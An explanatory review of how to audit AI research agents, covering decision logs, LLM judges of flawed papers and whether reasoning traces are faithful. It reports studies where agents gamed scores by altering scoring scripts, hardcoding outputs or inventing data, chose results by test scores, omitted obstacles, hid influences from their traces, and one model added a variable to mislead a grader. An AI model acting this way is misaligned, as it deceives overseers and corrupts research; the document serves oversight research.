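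| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Question to settle | How to estimate the programme's effect | Agent |
| Option rejected | Compare each school before and after it joined | Agent |
| Option chosen | Compare schools that joined with schools that did not | Agent; the script agrees |
| Reason | "The earlier years look incomplete" | Agent |
| Evidence cited | Attendance columns in the spreadsheet | Agent; the log shows that it opened the file |
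| What would reverse the choice | Complete figures for the year before joining at 80 or more of the 96 schools | Agent |
| Trial of the rejected option | None | Harness log |
| Time of entry | After the regression that gave 1.8 | Harness clock |

The last column keeps what the agent reported separate from what the machine observed, following a rule in *ExecWeave* (2026). Most of the entry is the agent's report, including the parts an auditor most wants.

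The form still improves on the original sentence because it replaces the vague "look incomplete" with a threshold of 80 schools, which an auditor can check. If 90 schools have complete figures, the agent's reason is false. If only 30 do, the reason is true, but the agent may have had another one. It made the entry after obtaining an estimate that it could report as a success, and it may not have wanted a further analysis that could undermine that result. The timing is grounds for suspecting this motive but doesn't confirm it.

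The entry also conflicts with the agent's script. If the gaps the agent noticed in the earlier years were zeros, it knew that a zero meant a missing figure, yet its script included them in the average. The auditor could have found this conflict in the original trace, but the form puts the reason next to the data it refers to.

So the fields make an agent's account easier to search, compare and sometimes refute, but they don't ensure that it is true. Vispute and Kadam accept this about their own format, warning that an agent may rationalise after the event or fill the fields with plausible but empty text. They reply that doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reported but still useful. The comparison is a reasonable argument that the format is useful, but experiments are needed to establish how often an agent's stated reasons are the real ones.

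### Options that leave no entry

The agent could have asked the department why the 18 schools left. It never wrote about this option, and the form has no row for ideas that did not occur to the agent. Software that displays alternatives has the same limit. *Atlas* (2026) describes a tree that shows the paths an agent pursued, deferred and ruled out, with a reason for each path it ruled out. *XScientist* (2026) describes a similar graph that keeps failed and discarded branches if the research system recorded them. Its validator checks that the graph is well formed, but a graph can be well formed even when a branch is missing.

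A list of rejected alternatives may omit an important option. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that kept receiving negative verdicts from their own AI reviews. Both reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its approach and started again, though they had the tools to do so. One declared instead that the method it was looking for could not exist and wrote a paper on that negative result. The requirement to produce a paper may have encouraged this. Starting again would appear in such a list only if the agent had considered it.

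How often this matters depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts failed runs of search agents by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, came before the agent had found a reliable direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, another test for AI assistants. Independent runs on the same question also tended to search in more varied directions on BrowseComp than on GAIA. This suggests that auditors could find some of the missing options by running the agent several times and listing those that appear in some runs but not in the one under audit. Someone who knows the subject would still have to supply options that the model never generates.

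### Reasons written before the result

A recorded reason is more than testimony if the agent has to commit to it before knowing the result, because an auditor can then compare it with what the agent does later. *DAGLoop* (2026) describes a system for automated AI research that links each observation to the decision it tests and the effect the agent expected. The agent debugs code that breaks, but it has to reconsider its expectation if a valid test misses its criterion. The predicted result in Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol could serve the same purpose. However, none of the rules they describe stops an agent from running the computation before registering the hypothesis, so an auditor would need to check the order against the tool log.

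Statements of intent allow a simpler check. Vispute and Kadam propose comparing the agent's record with a second log that the agent does not control. An agent that claims to have searched a system's Montreal region when the call went to Ashburn would fail this check, whatever its reasons. Vispute and Kadam have described the method but have not yet published results.

Scientists already use a version of this commitment, called preregistration, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the case for it in studies that use AI agents as experimental subjects. Critics object that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, since a researcher can run many and register the one that worked. The paper argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary,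 and its template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests. Researchers can lie about these tests, but they risk being exposed by the record. A science agent that lied would run the same risk, provided that the log covers every place where it could have tried the analysis beforehand.

Suppose the breakfast agent had written, before running any regression, that it would analyse all 240 schools and count every school that joined as a participant. The later exclusion would then clearly depart from its plan, and the department could ask why. Suppose instead the agent had planned from the start to leave out schools that quit within a year. If the log was complete, the estimate of 0.6 could not have prompted that choice, but the exclusion would still bias the estimate in the programme's favour.

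## Which errors do logs reveal that the finished paper hides?

An auditor with the log of the breakfast run can see the estimate of 0.6 that is missing from the report. Researchers can measure how much the logs help by giving an auditor the same flawed papers with and without them and counting the flaws it finds each time.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper. The predecessor of The AI Scientist v2 had reported better efficiency although its method increased the computation. The study first looked for flaws in how the two systems worked, then tested whether an LLM judge could detect such flaws.

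### A puzzle that no model had seen

Machine-learning researchers usually test a method on a benchmark, a shared dataset with a standard way of scoring. Existing benchmarks would have made the results hard to interpret. A language model may have memorised parts of them in training, or may choose one because it is popular. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a puzzle. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The AI system has to devise a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, test the method and write a paper about it.

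The examples are split into a training set that a method learns from, a validation set on which the researcher compares versions of the method, and a test set for one final measurement. Because the puzzle was artificial, Luo and colleagues could build a separate experiment for each of four flaws.

| Possible flaw | Set-up | Sign of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 20 puzzles from easy to very hard, with random names, in shuffled order | The system picks easy puzzles more often than hard ones |
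| Data leakage (using test data to build the method) | Wrong labels on 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that even the correct rule scores only 80% or 70% | The system reports a score above that ceiling |
| Metric misuse | Two equally valid scores, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours, plus wrong labels that lower one more than the other | The system reports only the higher score |
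| Selective reporting | Five finished experiments, with their test scores in the opposite order to their training and validation scores | The system's choices follow the test scores |

### Data that the paper did not mention

Each system ran 20 times on the puzzles with wrong labels. No system clearly used test data to build its method, but several scores were above the ceiling for another reason. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.48% in a fourth, although the correct rule would have scored only 80% or 70%. In these runs and one more, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, even though its instructions included a script for loading the full dataset.

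Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. In one, it used part of the data and scored 71%, one point above the ceiling. In the other, it generated its own dataset and scored 66%. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither paper mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted such changes too. Unreported changes like these are silent decisions, analytic choices an agent makes in its code but does not state in its write-up.

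A reader who knew that a fifth of the labels were wrong would be suspicious of a perfect score. In ordinary research nobody knows the ceiling, so the same score could pass for a breakthrough. The 66% was below 70%, so it would not have alerted even a reader who knew the ceiling. An auditor needs the code or the log to find that error.

### Choosing results by their test scores

A test set measures accuracy fairly only if nobody uses its scores to choose what to report. Suppose five methods would each solve 70% of puzzles in the long run, and the test set contains 1,000 puzzles. Luck will typically move each score up or down by about 1.4 points. If each method's luck is independent of the others', the best of the five scores will average about 71.7%. A researcher who falsifies nothing but reports only the best score will therefore overstate that method's accuracy by about 1.7 points on average.

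Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems select results this way, using five finished experiments from each of 20 projects. In the original sets, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. In altered copies, they reversed the order of the test scores and left the other scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way from both versions. Each system made 200 choices from each version.

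| System | Chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores: original, then altered | Chose the experiment with the worst: original, then altered |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, then 43.5% | 1%, then 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82%, then 31.5% | 0%, then 49% |

The cause is the design of the systems, which both ask a language model to judge the finished experiments and show it the test scores. An auditor could discover this from the system's code before any run, but not from a paper that describes only the winning experiment. The damage the flaw does in normal use is less certain. The three scores usually agree, and when they do, the system would often make the same choice without seeing the test score. The flaw matters most when several candidates are close and luck decides which one has the highest test score.

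### Habits that one log cannot show

Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. The list was reordered for each run, so the first four benchmarks changed and varied in difficulty. An auditor with one log would see that the system had chosen four benchmarks, and perhaps that they came first on the list, but the selection might have been sensible. The habit became apparent only across many runs.

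The AI Scientist v2 had a different bias. When its instructions included the best previous score on each puzzle, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, the share was 18%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. Again, there could be a good reason for using easy benchmarks in a single paper.

The order in which the instructions listed the scores also affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. When the shape-weighted score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the wrong labels had made it the lower score. When the colour-weighted score came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that either system was picking flattering scores. A reader of a single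 paper with one score missing might well suspect this, so records of repeated runs can also provide evidence against such a suspicion.

### Giving an LLM judge the logs

For each flaw, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects, half of which contained it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, judged whether each project had the flaw. It received the project's paper and written rules for detecting that flaw, and had to answer yes or no. In a second condition, it also received the logs and code.

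| Flaw | Flawed projects caught: paper alone, then with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged: paper alone, then with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67%, then 87% | 52%, then 42% |
| Data leakage | 47%, then 83% | 56%, then 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42%, then 76% | 44%, then 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32%, then 67% | 25%, then 27% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, to 74%. The F1 score, which combines the share of flawed projects caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. For selective reporting, the judge caught twice as many flawed projects with almost no increase in false alarms, which makes sense because a discarded experiment may leave no sign in the paper. The study's proposal that journals should demand logs and code rests on these results.

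Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted examples. To plant a leak, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match. Leakage showed the largest improvement of the four flaws, but the judge was finding evidence that the researchers had put in the record, and a real leak might leave less. The examples of selective reporting and poor benchmark choice are more realistic because they came from the systems' own behaviour.

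*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), the journal version of the study, adds a fifth flaw: replacing, altering or inventing data without clearly disclosing it. With this flaw included, the judge's accuracy was 53.7% from the paper alone (F1 0.42) and 81.5% with logs and code (F1 0.81). Luo and colleagues also caution that the judge is not a general scientific auditor, since it follows rules written for particular flaws.

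### How many flags would be right?

Half the projects in the 2025 test were flawed. If flaws are rarer among real papers, more of the judge's flags will be wrong. Take 1,000 papers, 100 of which report selectively, and a judge that has the logs and code and performs as it did in that test:

- It catches 67% of the 100 flawed papers, which is 67.
- It wrongly flags 27% of the 900 sound papers, which is 243.
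- Of its 310 flags, 67 are right, or about 22%.

If the judge saw only the papers, 32 of its 257 flags would be right, or about 12%, which is hardly better than choosing papers at random. The logs therefore help considerably, but nearly four in five of the papers flagged with them would still be sound. For half the flags to be right, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about 7% of sound papers. An unflagged paper would be less likely than average to be flawed, since 33 of those 690 papers would be, just under 5%.

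Checking for several flaws at once makes a false alarm more likely. Given logs and code, the judge wrongly flagged 42%, 22%, 29% and 27% of sound projects for the four flaws. If those errors are independent, about 77% of papers with none of the flaws would get at least one flag (1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73).

The journal version's figures are better. On a balanced set of projects, an accuracy of 81.5% and an F1 score of 0.81 imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 16% of sound projects. If one paper in ten were flawed, roughly a third of the judge's flags would be right. Newer models may do better than the lightweight one from 2025. Flags this unreliable can help an editor decide which logs to read closely, but they aren't grounds for rejecting a paper.

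### Agents that score their own work

The two systems in that study were early ones, but newer agents also produce inflated results. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked coding agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems such as classifying minerals. In a pilot, the agent received the original research code and all the data, and reported its own score. Severe gaming of the evaluation occurred on 5 of 12 tasks. It took several forms:

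- reporting the score on a favourable part of the test set
- using information from the test set to tune the model
- changing the scoring script, or inventing a new way to score
- writing the final outputs directly into the code, or hiding a failure by claiming that usable model files had disappeared by accident

Zhong and colleagues note that none of this requires malicious intent. Published research code often lacks a clear definition of the score or a fixed test set, so an agent trying hard to raise the score can end up exploiting those gaps.

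For the main experiment, the researchers repaired the code and kept the test data away from the agents. A separate agent ran each submitted model on the test data, and another audited the log of the run. Across 25 tasks and four agents, the auditor flagged no misconduct. This is some evidence that the agents didn't cheat, because auditors built on models from three companies each caught every known case of cheating in the pilot's logs. But withholding the test data had already removed most of the opportunities to cheat, so the experiment can't show how much the audit added.

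*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which research agents gamed their scores. In two of them, the agents described the exploit in a notebook or final message before the operator noticed it in the scores. In one notebook, the agent wrote that it intended to use the loophole. Reading the notebooks takes little effort, but it won't catch an agent that doesn't write down what it is doing.

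Reported numbers may also not match the log. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* cites a study by Kim, Geng and colleagues, *Into the Unknown* (2026), which gave leading agents open research problems. Most of the resulting papers reported results that did not trace back to the logs. The logs also partly explain why, because they show that the agents checked their own work leniently and revised earlier steps too rarely.

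### Running the code again

An auditor who has the code and data can run the experiment instead of relying on a description of it. A large 2026 trial suggests this makes a considerable difference. Over 12 weeks, AI agents from 35 laboratories published 936 computational studies on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. According to Times Higher Education, people chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. When evaluation relied on the text alone, the agents often overstated null findings (results that show no effect) and overlooked errors in the experimental code.

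In the final week, one laboratory launched a journal in which agents wrote, edited and reviewed the papers. Its reviewers read the code and reran experiments on the original data, which let them catch flaws that AI reviewers given only the text had missed. A Vietnamese news report, Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), adds that checking important review criticisms against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases had already drawn a serious criticism, so the proportion may not hold for the rest of the 936 studies.

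The agents' papers nevertheless looked rigorous. Two AI judges compared 202 of them with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives average scores for experimental rigour of 9.02 out of 10 for the agents and 7.00 for people. For whether claims matched the evidence presented, the scores were 9.32 and 7.23. The judges rated the text of the papers, and the results from rerunning code suggest that such ratings are weak evidence about the experiments.

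*FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrication as a mismatch between a paper and its code. Either the code does something other than the method in the paper, or running it gives results other than those reported. This definition can include honest mistakes, but it is easier to apply than one that depends on intent.

### Obstacles and abandoned ideas

A report can mislead by omission even if all its numbers are correct. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI compared its new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The models performed about the same on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests the new ones more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. More capable models will therefore not necessarily be more open about what went wrong. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced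 these omissions.

Logs are good for catching this kind of omission because a failed attempt to open a file normally leaves an error message. If the breakfast agent had been unable to open the codebook, software could have found the failed call and checked whether the report mentioned it.

Abandoned ideas take much more work to find. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* involved over a hundred hours of log analysis, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents proposed directions that impressed expert reviewers, then quickly rejected them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how often to seek reviews. Software could check a log against a rule about time, but someone had to judge both the idea and the evidence to recognise that an agent had dropped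 a good idea on poor evidence.

### Errors that break a written rule

Most of the errors that logs exposed in these studies conflict with something written, such as an instruction, a standard procedure or the paper's own account. Some are execution errors, such as faulty experimental code or training data that contain the test set. Others are framing errors that break a known rule, such as discarding part of a dataset the agent was supposed to use or picking a result by its test score. The evidence comes almost entirely from computational research, mainly machine learning, which has unusually explicit rules about test data. In other fields, an agent may choose among several defensible analyses without breaking any rule.

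There is much less evidence about interpretation errors. The overstated null findings in the alphaXiv trial are an example, but none of the four flaws in the 2025 detection test is a conclusion that goes beyond sound results. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes software for checking agents' papers against their code, acknowledges a similar limit, since a paper and its code can agree and still share a flawed assumption, an unsuitable design or a wrong conclusion.

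A judge checking the log for selective reporting could find the 0.6 missing from the breakfast run's report. A check for undisclosed data changes would not flag the exclusion of the 18 schools, because the report disclosed it.

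## Does an agent's written reasoning report what drove its decisions?

The breakfast agent's report and its reasoning trace give the same reason for leaving out the 18 schools, so comparing them would not reveal a different motive. Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by interfering with the run. They add something to the prompt that ought to affect the answer and check whether the trace mentions it, or they alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

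### Planting a hint

In one common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then reads the trace, which is unfaithful if it justifies B without mentioning the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that biasing cues such as suggested answers swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

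Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The 498 questions came from two standard exams for language models, and the six types of hint included a user's opinion, metadata and a chance to game the grading. The 41,832 runs were enough for every model to answer each question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the trace acknowledged the influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

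The low figures from 2025 therefore don't describe language models in general, and an auditor would need the acknowledgment rate for the particular model behind the agent. The rate also varies with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a user's opinion in only 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. In scientific work, a client's message can act as a similar hint, since it often reveals the result the client hopes for.

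These rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a trace contains an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, some classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than expected by chance. Small differences in these rates are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

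Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. If science agents behave similarly, their traces will be least informative when a shortcut leads to the right answer. For example, an agent might remember a published result and write as though it had found it in the data.

A hint test can only detect an influence that the researcher planted. In a real run nobody knows what to look for, and a single transcript may not help. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when a model bends its answers towards users' beliefs, each conversation can look coherent, and the pattern appears only when someone compares several. The education department could rerun the breakfast agent with and without a sentence saying that the minister hopes to expand the programme,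 and count how often it drops the 18 schools. (Changing the data instead of the message would test something else, whether the conclusion follows from them.)

### Altering the trace

The second kind of test alters the trace and checks whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. How much the answers changed varied substantially from task to task.

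*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) ran a similar experiment on an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Software reversed the logic of the first step in a trace, the agent carried on from there, and a second model scored how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that people do not cause global warming, and its final answer was still almost identical to the original.

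The evidence is too weak to support Khanzadeh's conclusion that traces on factual questions are "Reasoning Theater". The agent wrote new steps after the altered one, and Khanzadeh notes that in these steps it often identified the contradiction and returned to its usual answer. A trace that contains such a correction may be faithful. The reported rates of 92% and 96% are also doubtful, because the paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but reports an audit of 30 traces, too few to produce those rates in two separate categories. The contrast with mathematics is still plausible, because a model that remembers a fact can recover from a bad first step, whereas the result of a calculation depends on the steps before it.

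In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it must avoid Einstein, with either an outrageous reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one (pseudo-scientific groups have exploited his name). They then asked the model why it had not mentioned him.

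| Model | Expected item on the list: no insertion | Outrageous reason inserted | Mild reason inserted | Gave the outrageous reason when asked | Gave the mild reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text usually changed the list, so the trace does affect the answer. But when the models explained themselves afterwards, they mostly gave an unrelated, respectable reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues asked for an explanation after all 30,000 altered runs, including those in which the item had stayed on the list. If every disclosure came from a run that had dropped the item, DeepSeek-R1's rate among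 those runs would be about 63% for mild reasons and about 7% for outrageous ones.

An auditor should therefore trust an explanation written after a decision less than the trace that preceded it. The text under the breakfast report's heading for rejected alternatives is an explanation of this kind. The experiment is less informative about ordinary reasoning because the inserted sentences were close to commands, and a model may follow a command in its trace without basing its other answers on what it writes there.

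### Measuring what bypasses the trace

Hints and insertions have to be designed afresh for each task. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a measure that applies to any task. They treat a run as a path from the prompt P to the trace C to the answer A. In a faithful run, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer passes through the trace. If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the trace is incomplete, and the size of this bypass is a quantity called conditional mutual information:

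I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the answer after reading only the trace, and the second is their uncertainty after also reading the prompt. The difference is how much information the prompt adds about the answer.

Suppose the department runs the breakfast agent 200 times and includes the sentence about the minister in half of the runs. The agent drops the 18 schools in 80 of the 100 runs with the sentence and in 20 of the 100 without it. Up to the moment of decision, every trace contains the same lines about schools that got little of the programme. A reader who sees only these lines knows that the agent drops the schools half the time, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. For a reader who also knows which message the agent received, the split is 80–20 and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The bypass is the difference,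 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. If the agent had written about the minister's hopes whenever the sentence was present, knowing the prompt would not have reduced the reader's uncertainty any further, and the bypass would be zero.

However, a bypass of zero does not guarantee that the trace discloses what influenced the answer. If each trace had one more line, either "so I will leave them out" or "so I will keep them in", the trace would determine the answer by itself and the bypass would fall to zero, but the minister would still go unmentioned. The measure can show that an influence passed through the text, but not that the text names it.

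Jia and colleagues add two requirements. The trace should contain enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), and changing the trace should change the answer (necessity). A trace can meet any one of the three without meeting the others. But even a trace that met all three could contain a smooth argument for dropping the schools without any mention of the minister.

In practice, researchers have to approximate these quantities. One method blocks the model's access to the prompt or the trace while it produces the answer, and measures how far the probabilities of different answers shift. Another uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each word. Jia and colleagues tested both methods on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models, acting as judges, found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B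 in 54.3%. The gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the measure that blocked access to the trace ranked DeepSeek higher. This is a modest test, because a worthless measure would rank two models correctly half the time. Gradients also require access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor of a closed model doesn't have.

### When a model cannot do without the text

Most of the unfavourable results come from tasks that a model can do with little or no written reasoning, such as following a hint to option B or leaving Einstein off a list. A model might behave quite differently on a problem that it cannot solve without writing out its reasoning.

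The way a model produces text gives good reason to expect its written reasoning to reflect what drove its decisions, at least on long problems. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do before writing that token. If a problem needs more work than that, the model has to spread the work over many tokens and write its intermediate results in the text, where later steps can use them. It cannot easily write a false account instead, because it needs the text to work out the answer.

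Emmons and colleagues, who devised the legibility and coverage scores, make this claim in the title of another 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists that paper among Google DeepMind's outputs. Von Arx of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also argued in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the task is too hard to do without it. Khanzadeh's mathematics results fit the claim, though they may be weak evidence, because altering a step usually altered the answer.

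A trace can also be useful without being complete. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that overseers only need text that correlates with the behaviour they are worried about, not a perfect copy of the model's computation. Some of the research agents that gamed their scores wrote about the exploit in their notebooks, and those notes were useful whatever else they left out. The breakfast trace likewise gives an auditor leads to follow, even if it never mentions disappointment.

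So hint studies may well make traces look worse than they are for difficult work. However, whether a task is too hard to do without writing depends on the model, and newer models can do more before they need to write. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's report that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A calculation that a 2025 model had to write out may barely appear in a 2026 model's trace. Training that puts pressure on the content of traces can also make them less revealing.

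### Reasoning text as working state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that models need their reasoning text but that it doesn't explain anything. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write down what they will need in the next interval, such as a partial result, but not the mental arithmetic behind it. They might also use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

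A language model starts again from the text after each token, and the text is all that carries over from one step to the next. Levy and colleagues therefore call the text "state", a term from computing for the information a process needs to continue. Unlike a log, which records what happened, state only has to make the next step possible, and many different histories could have led to the same state.

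They illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program works out each number from all the earlier ones by multiplying them in pairs and adding the products:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but that list doesn't explain 42 because it leaves out the multiplication. A program that computed two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second would write 1, 5, 42, leaving out half the numbers as well. Another program might add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who assumed these were the numbers it had computed would be wrong about all of them.

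The last program is hypothetical, and some evidence counts against reading real traces as a code of this kind. When Hao and colleagues inserted an English sentence about avoiding Einstein, the models followed its ordinary English meaning. Levy and colleagues go too far when they say flatly that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, since one of Young's models acknowledged the hint nine times out of ten. Their point about missing steps is stronger, because it follows from how the models work.

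It is also compatible with the argument from necessity. A model that needs 5 and 14 later must get them into the text somehow, but it doesn't need to write down the multiplication or why it is computing this sequence. An auditor can therefore trust the intermediate results in a trace more than the stated motives. The results are also easier to check, since anyone can recalculate them.

### Which kind of task is a choice of sample?

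A science agent does most of its long calculations in code, so a reader can find out how the breakfast agent arrived at 1.8 without the trace. The decisions left to the model are mostly short, such as which schools to include, which comparison to run and which verb to use in the report.

The model may have decided to drop the 18 schools without working anything out. The 0.6 was already in the prompt, and excluding participants who leave early is common in data analysis. The model could have made the choice within a few words and then written a justification that a reader might well find convincing. The necessity argument gives little reason to trust that justification, because the model did not need it to make the choice.

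A reasoning trace is more informative when an agent has to work out why an instrument gives inconsistent readings, or plan a series of experiments in which each depends on the last. An agent that wanted a significant result and tried to predict which of five data exclusions would produce one might also have to write the comparison down. But it could more easily run all five as code. The log would then show five regressions, and the trace might not include the agent's reason for running them.

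The trace is therefore likely to be most faithful about long derivations, many of which the log already covers, and least constrained on questions of framing, where the log doesn't record reasons. This is an inference from how models work rather than an experimental result. Young tested exam questions, Hao and colleagues lists, and Khanzadeh short queries, but none of them had an agent choose a sample or a control variable. An agent that deliberates at length over such a choice might depend on its text more than this inference suggests.

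### Raw reasoning and summaries

An auditor may not have the raw trace. Whoever runs an open-weight model can store everything it writes, but Hao and colleagues excluded closed models from their study because those models' raw reasoning is not publicly accessible. An outside auditor of an agent built on a closed model has only what the provider returns. If that is a summary, it contains only part of a trace that was already selective.

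Suppose the breakfast trace had contained the line "without leavers the effect is significant, use that". A summary of the trace might include only that the agent had "refined the sample". Even if the harness stored that summary carefully, the record would not show that the incriminating line was missing.

In Young's results, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. Brevity could also account for part of the gap, since a final answer need not include every consideration. A keyword search is also a crude way to count. Either way, an auditor who had only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

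### Reading internal activity

Another source of evidence is a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, which interpretability researchers try to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into English. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. This objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. The hope is that the second copy can succeed only if the description carries real information about the activation.

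In one of their cases, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The instructions presented tool outputs as hidden from the user but also told the model to report results accurately. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure, and a separate method of tracing influences inside the network supported this. An ordinary log would expose the mismatch between 492 and 491, and the internal evidence adds a probable cause. The model was right this time, but an agent that silently reports the value it expected instead of the one it measured would be dangerous in any experiment with a surprising result.

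In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and put a variable called `No_macro_used=True` in its code. Its written output contained no reasoning about a grader, but the variable was described in its translated activations as a way to mislead a grader.

The translations also contain invented details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they are accurate about general topics roughly 64% of the time, but about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. If a translation of the breakfast agent's activations mentioned a disappointing estimate, an auditor could give that some weight, but should give much less to a specific figure such as 0.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens, but they could establish this only for claims about the text the model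 had read, because anyone can check those against the text. No such record exists for what the model believed or wanted, so the researchers look for support for those claims from other methods.

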